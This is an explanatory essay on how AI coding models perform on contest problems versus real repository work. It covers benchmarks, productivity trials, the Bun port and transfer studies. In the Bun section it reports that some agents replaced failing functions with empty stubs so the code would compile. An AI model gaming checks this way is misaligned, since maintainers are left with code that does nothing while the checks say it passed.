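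Only four of those 15 attempts had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and one had a functional error that the tests had missed. The staff estimated that fixing each would take 26 minutes on average, whereas the original work had taken the projects' maintainers 1.3 hours. By that estimate, a rejected draft could still have saved a maintainer a good deal of work. But the estimate is rough, covers only four attempts, and comes from people who do not maintain the projects.

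Code quality can affect how a program behaves after later changes. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the task was to send every warning in a program through one new function. Some warnings run to several lines. Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line of these through the new function and printed the remaining lines directly, as the old code had done. Users see the same text either way. But if a maintainer later changes the function so that warnings go to a file, only the first line of each long warning will go there, and the rest will still appear on the screen.

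A contest judge would accept both versions, because it compares outputs and nobody will edit the program again. Andrew He, who reviewed the models' work on this task for the software company Cognition, has two gold medals from the informatics olympiad and one of the highest Codeforces ratings in the United States.

### Newer models and stricter reviewers

Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, built FrontierCode to measure whether a maintainer would merge a model's code. More than 20 open-source developers wrote the first version's 150 tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. The task descriptions are about a third as long as SWE-Bench Pro's, so the model has to work out more of what the maintainer wants.

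The developers also wrote the criteria for grading each task. Some are ordinary tests. Others limit which files the model may change, or check that the tests the model wrote fail on the old code, as a useful test should. For readability and design, a language model grades the code against the maintainer's written instructions. Some criteria are blocking, meaning a maintainer would refuse to merge code that fails them. A solution that fails any blocking criterion scores zero, and other solutions get a weighted share of the marks.

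Claude Opus 4.8 had the best score in June 2026, with 34.3% on the 100 hardest tasks. In October, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced a harder set, with larger changes and 43% more blocking criteria. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% on it, GPT-6 Astra 42.8% and Gemini 4 Argon 26.3%. Gemini is slightly ahead of GPT-6 Astra on DeepSWE, which tests only behaviour, but more than 16 points behind it on FrontierCode 2.0. Code quality may not explain all of this difference, because the tasks also differ, but a high score for working code doesn't guarantee a high score on FrontierCode 2.0.

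At least 45.5% of Claude Opus 5.5's solutions clear every blocking criterion, and the share is probably higher because a solution that clears them all can still lose marks for style. These scores therefore do not mean that maintainers would reject more than half of its solutions.

FrontierCode also has no human score for comparison. The maintainers in METR's study rejected a third of the solutions their own projects had merged, and FrontierCode's standard may be higher. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the one the project originally accepted, partly because Cognition kept finding faults during audits. An AI agent found a security hole in one accepted solution.

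FrontierCode's tasks are difficult partly because the criteria cover things the task description leaves out. For example, a description may mention a bug in one part of the program, and the model has to fix the same bug in another part too. Contest organisers would treat such a gap as a fault in the problem statement, but FrontierCode's designers leave it in on purpose because users of coding agents also leave things out. The slow export is an extreme case, with almost everything left out.

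### After the merge

A merged change may still need fixing later, and researchers can check for this in public repositories without asking maintainers to grade anything. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 merged pull requests by AI agents and compared them with human ones in the same repositories. The odds of a later fix were 1.62 times as high for the agents' changes. If 10 in 100 human changes needed fixing, about 15 in 100 agent changes would. The same agent made the later fix in 69.6% of cases.

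*Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) is more favourable to AI. It compares five agents' pull requests with a matched human group from December 2024 to July 2025. Maintainers undid changes by OpenAI's Codex about half as often as human changes, and the agents' code overall was less likely than human code to contain patterns that security researchers regard as warning signs. The agents varied a lot, though, and newer models have long since replaced all the ones they ran on.

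These results reflect human work as well as AI work. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites a study by Watanabe and colleagues in which maintainers merged most pull requests from the agent Claude Code, but people had first revised nearly half of the merged ones. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code.

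Merging may also be becoming a weaker standard. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined reviews in open-source repositories for AI research. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, a typical regular contributor's code output nearly tripled. The number of human comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of its early level for AI-assisted pull requests and to 46% for others, roughly as it would if reviewers wrote the same number of comments while the amount of code grew. An agent's merge rate in 2026 is hard to compare with a human's in 2023 because the 2026 reviewers probably looked less closely.

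Maintainers have started to resist careless AI contributions. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) collected pull requests that maintainers had labelled as "slop", meaning careless AI output. They were rare until mid-2025 and peaked at 342 in May 2026. Only 13.9% of them included a disclosure at the outset that AI was involved.

### Whether AI makes developers faster

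An AI's first draft can help a developer even if it isn't mergeable, as long as using it saves time overall. METR tested this in a randomised trial in the first half of 2025. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one, and the developers recorded how long it took. With AI, tasks took 19% longer, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Bowley (2026) points out in *METR's developer productivity research* that the developers thought AI had sped them up.

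METR thinks the gap between tests and maintainers' standards makes this result a little less surprising. A developer who gets working code in five minutes may feel well ahead but then spend an hour on the documentation, the tests and the parts of the code that don't fit the project.

The slowdown in METR's first trial is probably out of date. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, 10 of them from the first. METR (2026) estimates that AI cut task time by 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones, but both confidence intervals include zero.

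The second trial was also biased against AI because developers left out some of the tasks where it would have helped most. Between 30% and 50% of them said they held back tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting any task that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. Other developers declined to take part, partly because METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. METR believes AI was speeding developers up by early 2026, but it considers its data very weak evidence of how much and is redesigning the study.

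Evidence from inside AI companies points to larger gains. Epoch AI analysed 7,524 pull requests that OpenAI merged into the public Codex repository between April 2025 and June 2026. For each one, three language models estimated how many hours an experienced engineer would have needed without AI, and Epoch used the middle estimate. It then spread those hours over the days the author had worked on the change. For example, a 30-hour change that the author worked on over three days adds 10 hours to each day.

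Among 41 core contributors, 8.2% of working days in the second quarter of 2026 (about 69 of 844) produced more work than an unaided engineer could do in 24 hours. The share was 2.0% a year earlier, but that was only 2 days out of 101. It was 1.0% at the end of 2025, so the increase doesn't depend on those two days.

These changes have passed a real review, unlike most benchmark solutions, although the reviewers were colleagues at a company that sells the tool. The hour estimates are less reliable, since for a typical change the highest of the three was 2.5 times the lowest. Epoch also treats the totals as an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less, or something simpler.

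Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. From this figure, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates that coding agents must have at least doubled a researcher's output, though others at METR disagree. The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that each line is as good and as concise as before, and METR's maintainers rejected many of the older models' solutions for problems of this kind.

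### Half a million lines in eleven days

Bun, a program for running and packaging JavaScript code, has more than 22 million downloads a month. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used AI to translate its 535,496 lines of code, not counting comments, from the programming language Zig into Rust. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) reports that the work took 11 days from start to merge and would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed a year.

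Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and used a pre-release version of its model Claude Fable 5. But outsiders can check that the result is in use. Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code has run on the Rust version since June, and Willison (2026) found the unreleased version number in an ordinary copy of Claude Code.

Recurring crashes and memory leaks prompted the port. Zig programmers have to specify when to release each piece of memory, and they sometimes forget or release it twice. Rust's compiler rejects many of these mistakes before the program can run.

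The existing program served as the specification. Sumner wanted Rust code that looked like a line-by-line translation, with the same structure and behaviour. After about three hours of discussion, Claude wrote a guide matching each Zig pattern to a Rust one, and other agents worked out how long every piece of data had to stay in memory. Then up to 64 agents at once translated the 1,448 files. Two others checked each translation against the guide and the original.

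The compiler and then Bun's own test suite served as the judge. The compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which the agents divided among themselves. They then worked through the test suite, which makes more than 1.3 million checks on Linux. The team had written the tests in TypeScript, a relative of JavaScript that Bun runs, so the same tests worked on the old program and the new one. In two days the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the port only when every test passed on six combinations of operating system and processor, with no tests removed or skipped.

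This resembles o3's method of checking a fast program against a slow one, except that the reference program already existed and was half a million lines long. It also shared a weakness of automatic judging. When Sumner asked for code that compiled, some agents replaced functions that had errors with empty ones, which compiled but did nothing. Sumner noticed and told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it.

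### What the tests missed

The port introduced 19 known regressions, all of which the team has fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently.

In one case, the Zig code carried out a step inside a check that the step had succeeded. The Rust version used a kind of check that the compiler removes from release builds, so the step was removed too. As a result, a feature that updates a web page while a developer edits it stopped working in some projects, though it still worked in debug builds.

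Another regression came from a placeholder number an agent had left in the code, which lowered the number of long file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000. Some real projects had more than that. A contest author would have stated the largest allowed input and tested a program at that size. Bun's users had never agreed to a limit, and apparently none of the tests came near one.

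Still, 19 faults is not many for a change of a million lines, and the new version fixes 128 bugs that the last Zig version has. After the merge, the team kept looking for faults with 11 rounds of security review and a program that feeds random input to Bun around the clock.

### How close a port comes to a contest problem

Of the five conditions for a closed task, a port can nearly meet the three that the slow export failed most badly. Developers can settle almost any question about what the new program should do by checking the old one, even where the old behaviour was an accident. Bun used to ignore a stray byte at the end of certain text files, and the Rust version crashed on it. The team went back to ignoring the byte, without having to debate what was right. The agents also had all the code and tests, and the tests checked the results automatically.

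Sumner did not treat the verdict as final, though. He tried the program by hand and read much of the code before merging, and he held back the official release for longer. The other two conditions do not hold at all, because millions of people use Bun and the team has to maintain it.

The maintainers' standard mattered here too. Sumner met it in an unusual way, by insisting on a translation close enough that anyone who knew the old code could follow the new code. Tests don't check for this, so a freer translation might have passed them all and still left the team with half a million lines that nobody understood. The drawback is that the Rust code keeps some of Zig's conventions, and about 4% of it still lies outside the compiler's memory protection.

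Some repository work comes even closer to a contest. Cognition quotes a task from the benchmark Terminal-Bench in which a model must write a faster replacement for part of NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks. The hidden tests compare the replacement's answers with the original's and require it to be at least 5,000 times as fast on average. This is practically a contest problem, with the old library in place of the author's solution. Because it is a benchmark task, it also has no users, and the work ends with the test result. Among changes that people depend on, a port with a thorough test suite is probably about the closest to a contest.

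The Bun port is therefore strong evidence that AI can do an enormous amount of work once somebody has settled what the result should be, but weaker evidence that it can decide what to build. Sumner made the decisions that the agents could not look up, such as whether to leave Zig and whether to replace the whole program at once. The team had also spent five years building the program and the tests that made the port possible. If the invoicing firm had its program translated in the same way, every test might pass, but the new version would still send the database one query per invoice.

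## How far skill carries between contests and repositories

If much repository work divides into pieces like contest problems, as it did in the Bun port, training a model on contests should also make it better at repository work. Training on repositories may also make it better at contests. Researchers call it transfer when training on one kind of task improves performance on another.

The direct way to measure transfer is to train one copy of a model only on contests and another only on repositories, then test both copies on both. The main published experiments either mix the two kinds of training or leave out the test needed to measure transfer.

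### From contests to repositories

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its model DeepSeek-R1 largely on problems with checkable answers in mathematics, contest programming and logic. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives scores for five versions of the model. The first, R1-Zero, learned by reinforcement learning alone. DeepSeek then built R1 from the same base model in four steps, two using reinforcement learning and two using imitation, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers.

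| Version | Training step | Codeforces rating | SWE-bench Verified | Aider Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 1,444 | 43.2% | 12.2% |
| Dev1 | Imitation of a few thousand examples | 1,534 | 39.6% | 6.7% |
| Dev2 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems | 1,687 | 44.6% | 25.6% |
| Dev3 | Imitation of broader data, including software engineering | 1,746 | 45.6% | 44.8% |
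| R1 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems and general requests | 2,029 | 49.2% | 53.3% |

Aider Polyglot tests code editing in several programming languages.

R1's contest rating is 585 points higher than R1-Zero's, which implies odds of about 29 to one that R1 would finish ahead in a contest. On SWE-bench Verified, R1 solved 30 more of the 500 tasks, a gain of six percentage points. From o1 to o3, whose training data is undisclosed, the SWE-bench Verified score rose about twice as much per rating point.

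Some of R1's six-point gain on SWE-bench may not come from contest training, because DeepSeek added software-engineering data at the Dev3 step. Neither R1-Zero nor Dev2 had that data, and Dev2 was rated 243 points higher but solved only seven more SWE-bench tasks. From Dev2 to R1, the rating rose by another 342 points and the model solved 23 more tasks. Most of the net gain therefore came after DeepSeek added the software data.

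The software data isn't clearly responsible, though. The Dev3 step raised Aider Polyglot by 19 points but SWE-bench by only one. The largest rise on SWE-bench, five points at Dev2, came from reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, and much of it only reversed the drop at Dev1. A score near 45% on 500 tasks also has a sampling error of about two points, so the individual steps are weak evidence.

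Guo and colleagues blame the small gain on slow grading. R1-Zero's training produced attempts in batches of 8,192. If each attempt takes one second to test, a batch needs a little over two hours of machine time, but at ten minutes each it needs 57 days. DeepSeek therefore did little large-scale reinforcement learning on software tasks. It planned to do more in later versions, for instance by letting training continue while the tests ran.

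This explanation suggests that more practice on repositories would have helped R1. It also implies that contest skill carried over only partly, because R1's limited practice on software would have mattered little if the skill had carried over fully.

Other teams have trained models much more narrowly on contests. In *DeepCoder*, Luo, Tan and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning on 24,000 contest-style problems to train a 14-billion-parameter model, which is small by current standards. Its Codeforces rating rose from 1,791 to 1,936. Its score on AIME, a school mathematics contest, rose from 69.7% to 73.8%, although this training included no mathematics. AIME has 30 problems a year, so the gain is only about one problem. This is weak evidence of transfer, and only to another closed task. The team reports no repository test.

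Ficek and colleagues, whose system beat the best human score at the 2026 informatics olympiad, had an even better opportunity to measure how contest training affects repository work. Their training raised a small model's score on LiveCodeBench Pro from 17.6% to 71.6%, a change large enough that any side effect on repository work should be easy to detect. But they report results only from contests, and they warn that their findings may not apply outside competitive programming.

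Model developers don't seem to rely on contest training to produce repository skill. *Nemotron-Cascade* describes reinforcement learning in stages, with a separate stage for software repair after the one for coding problems. It also notes that the best general-purpose open models with 8 or 14 billion parameters did poorly on SWE-bench Verified. By then, DeepCoder, a 14-billion-parameter model, was close to a low-effort version of o1 in contests.

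### From repositories to other tasks

Researchers at Meta avoided the problem of slow tests by not running any. Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RL*, started with about 11 million public pull requests and selected ones that fixed a reported bug. They left out every repository that SWE-bench uses. For each bug, the model received the issue and the full text of the relevant files, reasoned about the problem and wrote an edit. The reward R compared this edit with the one the project had merged:

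- R = −1 if the edit was in the wrong format.
- Otherwise, R = the similarity between the model's patch and the human patch, from 0 to 1.

A standard Python function computes the similarity by doubling the number of matching characters and dividing by the combined length of the two texts. If the human patch has 400 characters, the model's has 600, and 300 characters match in the same order, the reward is 2 × 300 / 1,000, or 0.6.

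This takes little compute, but it can be a poor measure of code quality. A patch with one wrong character may crash and still score close to 1, while a good repair written differently scores low. If the invoicing firm had merged the single large query, a model that wrote the file piece by piece would lose reward. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their reward may discourage alternative solutions. They also tried rewarding only exact matches, but the model almost never produced one, so it had little to learn from.

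The method produced a version of Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model, that solved 41.0% of SWE-bench Verified, the best result at the time for a model with under 100 billion parameters. That score required generating 500 candidate patches per issue and ranking them using tests the model had written. With 20 candidates, the score was 33.6%.

In a simpler comparison, the team gave each model the right files and allowed one attempt. Training raised the score from 5.4% to 34.8%, but this greatly overstates how much the model learned about fixing bugs, because much of the gain came from learning the answer format. Only 12.2% of the original model's answers were in a usable form, compared with 95.6% after training. Among usable answers, the original model was right about 44% of the time and the trained one about 36%. This doesn't mean that training made its repairs worse, since the original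 may have managed the format mostly on easier issues.

The team then tested the model on five other kinds of task. It also trained a second copy of Llama by imitation, on data made from the same pull requests and on other coding and conversation data.

| Test | Original | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing short functions | 76.2 | 73.2 | 79.9 |
| Using code libraries, first version | 28.4 | 25.7 | 28.4 |
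| Using code libraries, second version | 29.1 | 24.3 | 29.1 |
| Working out a program's input | 60.5 | 68.4 | 71.6 |
| Working out a program's output | 61.9 | 75.1 | 75.5 |
| Mathematics, required answer format | 63.2 | 54.0 | 73.7 |
| Mathematics, looser answer format | 70.9 | 71.7 | 73.7 |
| General knowledge | 86.5 | 85.3 | 86.8 |

Wei and colleagues overstate their results when they report improvement on all five kinds of task. Library use did not change, and general knowledge scores rose by only 0.3 points. Most of the gain in mathematics disappears when the grader accepts answers in another format. The clearest gains, of 11 and 14 points, were in working out a given program's input or output.

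Contestants do the same thing when they trace a faulty program by hand, so this training might help in contests, but the team did not test that. The closest task in the table is writing short functions, which is much easier than solving most contest problems.

### Seven models with a narrower gain

In *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026) at JetBrains, a company that makes programming tools, did include contest-style problems. They took seven public models that other teams had trained to fix issues like those in SWE-bench and compared each with the model it had started from.

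Three of the tests used code from Django, the source of almost half of SWE-bench Verified. The models had to write a missing function from its description, finish a half-written one, and repair a broken one. The fourth test used 341 contest-style problems from LiveCodeBench, which is easier than LiveCodeBench Pro. If training on SWE-bench tasks improves programming in general, the improvement should be easiest to see in the Django tests.

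| Model | Change on SWE-bench Verified (points) | Django tests improved | Change on LiveCodeBench (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent-LM-32B | +33.2 | 1 of 3 | −2.9 |
| Skywork-SWE | +31.0 | 1 of 3 | −0.9 |
| OpenHands LM 32B | +30.2 | 1 of 3 | −2.3 |
| R2EGym-32B-Agent | +27.4 | 1 of 3 | +1.5 |
| DeepSWE-Preview | +19.2 | 3 of 3 | −0.9 |
| R2EGym-7B-Agent | +17.2 | 1 of 3 | +2.1 |
| SWE-agent-LM-7B | +13.4 | 0 of 3 | −8.5 |

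Of the 28 comparisons outside SWE-bench, 18 got worse and 10 got better. (DeepSWE-Preview has no connection with Datacurve's DeepSWE benchmark.)

The contest results don't establish that the training did harm. Each model attempted each problem only once, and one problem is worth about 0.3 points. Apart from SWE-agent-LM-7B, no model gained or lost more than ten of the 341 problems. More strikingly, SWE-agent-LM-32B fixed about 166 more issues out of 500 than the model it came from, yet it was no better at contest problems.

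Formatting errors explain part of the decline on the Django tests. SWE-agent-LM-7B's score on writing functions fell from 52.9% to 5.9%, mainly because it wrapped its answers in tags meant for its usual harness, which the test could not parse. Across all seven models, formatting errors accounted for 47.2% of the new failures, and programming mistakes accounted for the rest.

The team also tested SWE-agent-LM-32B in a harness, where it had ten steps to find the right file and write the missing function. It succeeded 39.6% of the time, compared with 8.6% for the original model. When the models were given the file and only had to write the function, they scored 66.6% and 64.1%. The training had made the model much better at working through a harness, but hardly any better at writing the function. The harness skill is useful in a repository, where the model has to find the code first, but has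 little use in a contest.

### Why the two studies differ

Reinforcement learning may be one reason for the better results at Meta. Imitation trains a model to reproduce whole recordings of somebody else's work, including tags and habits unrelated to success. Reinforcement learning trains the model on its own attempts, which probably disturbs its other abilities less. The version trained by reinforcement learning beat the imitation version on all eight measures in the Meta table. But the two had different training data, and imitation also produced large gains at working out inputs and outputs.

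The JetBrains results partly fit this explanation. DeepSWE-Preview was the only one of the seven models to improve on all three Django tests. It was trained by reinforcement learning alone, according to *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026). But it also started from a different base model than the other six, and two of its three gains were under one point.

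Model size also matters. Of two SWE-agent-LM models from the same team, the 7-billion-parameter model lost 47 points at writing functions, while the 32-billion-parameter model gained 2.5 and mostly kept to the requested format. Llama, with 70 billion parameters, may have been large enough to learn a new way of answering without losing the old one.

Test conditions also differed from training more in the JetBrains study than in Meta's. Meta's model learned to answer in one go, and it answered the other tests the same way. Most of the seven public models had learned to work in many steps with tools, but JetBrains tested them without tools.

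The two papers' results are closer than their conclusions on the tests that are most alike. Meta's model gained 3.7 points at writing short functions, and six of JetBrains's seven models gained between 0.3 and 4.7 points at writing functions for Django. Both results suggest a small benefit for closely related tasks. Meta's model made its larger gains on kinds of tests that JetBrains did not use.

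### Learning to finish the work

Mehta and colleagues work at Surge AI, a company that supplies training data. In October 2026 they reported a broader improvement from reinforcement learning. They started with Kimi K2.7 Code, an open model with a trillion parameters, and trained it on 1,700 tasks written by experts. Of these, 1,000 asked for a change to a repository and 700 for a piece of work at the command line. The reward was

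R = G × (new checks passed / all new checks),

where G is 1 if every test of the existing behaviour still passes and 0 if any of them fails. A model that satisfies 3 of 12 new checks gets 0.25. One that satisfies all 12 but breaks something that used to work gets nothing. The command-line tasks had no existing behaviour to protect, so only the fraction counted.

Partial credit matters because training compares the model's eight attempts at a task and strengthens those that score above the group's average. If every attempt gets the same reward, the model learns nothing from that group. With pass-or-fail scoring, this happens in 43% of groups for a task the model solves 10% of the time. Partial credit can still separate an attempt that nearly worked from one that made no progress.

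| Benchmark | Tasks | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 | 60.1% | 64.8% |
| DeepSWE | 113 | 31.0% | 43.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | 67.4% | 82.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 74 | 1.4% | 12.1% |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 66 | 0.0% | 7.6% |
| SWE-Marathon | 20 | 5.0% | 25.0% |

All six scores rose. Two of the benchmarks used harnesses that were not part of the training, so the model had not just learned to use one set of tools. SWE-Marathon requires building complete systems, which can take hours and is also unlike anything in the training.

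The gains on SWE-Marathon, from one task to five, and on SWE-Bench Pro are not statistically significant individually. Terminal-Bench 4 is a revision of Terminal-Bench 3, so their results are not independent. But taken together, the results are very unlikely to be due to chance. The trained model is still well behind the leading models, which score over 70% on DeepSWE.

Even when the original model failed a DeepSWE task, it typically passed 86% of the tests for the new behaviour. One task in the study listed 20 requirements. The model built nearly everything but put two functions in the wrong place, so it failed 16 of 137 tests. After training, it put both functions where the description said and passed every test.

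Mehta and colleagues read pairs of attempts from before and after training and found that the trained model was better at covering every requirement, testing what the task had asked for, and leaving existing behaviour alone. It was also better at checking its work when it had no reference answer. To test a file decompressor, for example, it first wrote a compressor so it could check whether the decompressor recovered the original data. All these examples come from tasks the model solved only after training, so they don't show how often its habits changed overall.

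None of the six benchmarks is a programming contest. Some of the new habits should help in one, because writing a compressor to test a decompressor is much like o3 writing a slow program to check a fast one. A model that tests its code more carefully against the problem statement should also make fewer careless mistakes. But a contest has no existing behaviour to preserve, and its hardest part is usually finding the algorithm. In the longest-run problem, careful testing will expose a badly placed marker, but the model still has to think of using two markers. The most likely result is therefore a modest gain on problems the model can already nearly solve. Running both versions of Kimi on LiveCodeBench Pro would be an easy way to test this.

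A model may be able to learn such habits without training on code. In earlier work by the same group, training on long office tasks that included no software engineering raised a model's score on SWE-Bench Pro from 20.5% to 26.3%. An improvement in repository work after contest training could likewise come from greater persistence or care and have little to do with algorithms.

### Scores across different models

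Comparing existing models is easier than training new ones, but it gives weaker evidence about transfer. The four models in the next table date from 2024 and early 2025, and current models are far ahead. The comparison is still useful because Wei and colleagues list SWE-bench results for all four with the same harness, Agentless, which takes a model through a fixed series of steps. The ratings for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and R1 come from Guo and colleagues, and those for the other two come from OpenAI.

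| Model | Codeforces rating | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 717 | 50.8% |
| GPT-4o | 808 | 38.8% |
| o1-preview | 1,258 | 41.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2,029 | 49.2% |

The two scores rise together among the models other than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the pattern mostly disappears when Claude is included. R1 is rated 1,312 points higher than Claude, so the odds are about 1,900 to one that it would finish ahead in a contest, yet Claude did slightly better at fixing issues. Ratings from separate simulations can differ a lot. For example, Luo and colleagues put o1-preview at 1,658, 400 points above OpenAI's figure. But the ratings of Claude and R1 come from the same team, and a 400-point error would not close the gap between them.

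A model could be among the best of its time at repairing repositories while being poor at contests. Repository repair scores also depend on the harness, with published results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranging from 33.6% to 53.0% across the harnesses testers used.

The results are more regular for the three base models in the JetBrains study, which all belong to the Qwen series from the Chinese company Alibaba. They ranked in the same order on both benchmarks, scoring 1.8%, 7.0% and 23.0% on SWE-bench Verified and 15.2%, 28.2% and 61.0% on LiveCodeBench. The pattern did not hold after special training. SWE-agent-LM-32B scored 40.2% on SWE-bench, well above the best base model, but its 25.2% on LiveCodeBench was less than half of that model's score.

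Shibaev and colleagues accept that benchmarks can separate strong models from much weaker ones, but object to using a few of them to choose between models of similar strength. That seems right, and also limits what a correlation between contest and repository scores can show. As with o1 and o3, both scores may rise simply because newer models get more of both kinds of practice.

### Methods that carry over

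Researchers can also develop a training method on contests and then apply it to repositories. This can work even if a model's contest skill does not carry over. One training method, which compares a group of attempts at the same problem, was first developed for mathematics. DeepSeek used it for mathematics and contest code, Meta used it for repairs to repositories, and Surge AI used a later variant.

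Models often write code that is correct but slow, in repositories as well as in contests. In one test on repositories, Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced correct patches 81% of the time but achieved only 4.1% of the speed-up that experts did. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (Chambon, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studies this weakness in contests because contest problems have quick tests and many human solutions to compare with, whereas experiments on whole repositories take a lot of resources.

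Giving correct programs more reward for running faster hardly worked. The team was using problems from CodeContests, the dataset built for AlphaCode, whose tests took an average of 0.088 seconds to run, so small delays in the computer could hide any difference between a good algorithm and a bad one. The team generated larger inputs and moved the timing to separate machines, because running the same code on the busy training machines could change its ranking against human programs by an average of 41 percentage points.

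The form of the reward mattered just as much. When the team rewarded only speed, a small model stopped writing correct programs altogether. When they added a score for speed to a score for correctness, fast but wrong programs could still earn some reward, and only 35.8% of the model's programs were correct. The best version gave a positive reward only to correct programs that ranked among the fastest 30% of human solutions, and 46.2% of the model's programs were correct.

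On a larger model, the same rule raised the share of programs that were both correct and faster than at least half of human solutions from 30.7% to 50.4%, while the share that were correct at any speed stayed at about 70%. On LiveCodeBench, the trained model's programs were usually faster than those of a model trained only for correctness, but the trained model solved slightly fewer problems, 53.9% compared with 56.4%.

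Surge AI's reward has a similar safeguard, which keeps the model from making up for a serious failure by doing well on something else. A contest program gets no credit for speed if it is wrong, and a repository change gets no credit for new features if it breaks old ones.

Other choices don't carry over as easily. Luo and colleagues refused to give partial credit in contest training because a model might earn it by recognising common tests and printing their answers. Surge AI relied on partial credit because models rarely complete long repository tasks in full. It kept the new tests hidden from the model, which makes such cheating harder.

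Chambon and colleagues also depend on having many human solutions to the same problem, which repositories usually lack. A problem in CodeContests may have hundreds to rank a new program against, but a repaired issue normally has one merged fix. To train a model on problems like the slow export, a firm could borrow the isolated timing and the rule that wrong code gets no reward. It would have to replace the human ranking with another comparison, such as with the speed of the old export, and decide for itself how much faster was fast enough.

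## Whether contests are to software what chess is to strategy

After the 2025 ICPC finals, Google DeepMind compared Gemini's result to Deep Blue's 1997 victory over the chess champion Garry Kasparov and to AI's later defeat of a human Go champion (Booth, 2025, *Google hails 'profound leap' in problem-solving by its AI*). The company was describing the size of the achievement, but chess programs also give a reason to doubt how far contest skill extends. People had long admired chess as training in strategy, yet the programs that mastered it could not plan anything else. If contests are to software what chess is to strategy, a system could win every contest and still be unable to help with a slow export.

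### How AlphaZero learned chess

DeepMind's AlphaZero is a clear example of skill that can't be used outside board games. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) explain in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* that it learned chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, without studying any human games. It was given only the rules and started by playing at random.

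The rules of chess determine which moves are legal, what position follows each move, when the game ends, and who has won. AlphaZero could therefore use them as a perfect simulator to work out where any sequence of moves would lead, but it couldn't try every sequence. *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on reinforcement learning and games, puts the number of chess positions at about 10⁴⁷. At AlphaZero's speed of 80,000 positions a second, examining them all would take about 4 × 10³⁴ years.

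A neural network told the search where to look. For a position s, it computed

(p, v) = f(s),

where p gives a probability for every move and v estimates the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Before each move in training, AlphaZero ran 800 simulations. Each followed one line of play from the current position, favouring moves that the network considered likely, moves that had led to good positions, and moves it had rarely tried. AlphaZero then chose a move, with the most-visited moves the most likely choices. It played both sides in this way, which is called self-play.

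The finished games became training data. For each position, training adjusted the network to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a),

where z is the actual result and π(a) is the share of simulations that tried move a. (A further term keeps the network's parameters small.) Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and estimates v at 0.2. The search tries them 200, 520 and 80 times, or 25%, 65% and 10% of the total, and the player goes on to win. The first part of the formula is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64, which shrinks as v rises towards 1. The second part is 1.12, and it falls to its minimum of 0.86 when the network's probabilities match the search's. The network thus learns to guess at once what the search took 800 simulations to find, and the next search starts from better guesses.

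The chess version of AlphaZero trained for nine hours, playing 44 million games against itself on thousands of Google's AI chips. It then played 100 games against Stockfish, a champion chess program, winning 28 and drawing 72, even though Stockfish examined almost 900 times as many positions per second.

### Why the skill stayed on the board

AlphaZero's chess network takes in 119 grids of 8 × 8 numbers, which encode the last eight positions and details such as the right to castle. Its output covers 4,672 moves, each of which takes a piece from one square to another. The only reward is the result of the game. A military supply problem can't be encoded in these inputs, and none of the outputs could dispatch a truck. The network couldn't even play shogi, which has a 9 × 9 board and 11,259 encoded moves, so the AlphaZero team had to train a separate network for each game.

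AlphaZero's method transferred to new problems much better than the skill its networks learned. *Learning to Play* calls AlphaZero the first program to show that a program can be both general and strong, which is true of the algorithm but not of any of the trained networks. Google (2026) describes AlphaProof, which combines a language model with AlphaZero's search to prove mathematical statements, as the most direct descendant of its Go programs. With a companion system, AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, without any help from what AlphaZero had learned about chess.

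### Chess, contests and repositories compared

| | Chess | Contest problem | Repository task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Exact, and a program can simulate them | Exact, but in ordinary language | Partly unwritten, and people can change them |
| Information | Both players see the whole position | The statement has everything except the tests | In code, logs and people's heads |
| Actions | One of 4,672 encoded moves | Any program within the size limit | Editing code, but also asking, measuring or declining |
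| Judge | The rules | Hidden tests | Tests, then a maintainer, then users |
| Opponent | One, who wants to win | None, although the author chooses awkward tests | Usually none, but many people with plans of their own |
| End | Win, loss or draw | The verdict | None while people use the software |

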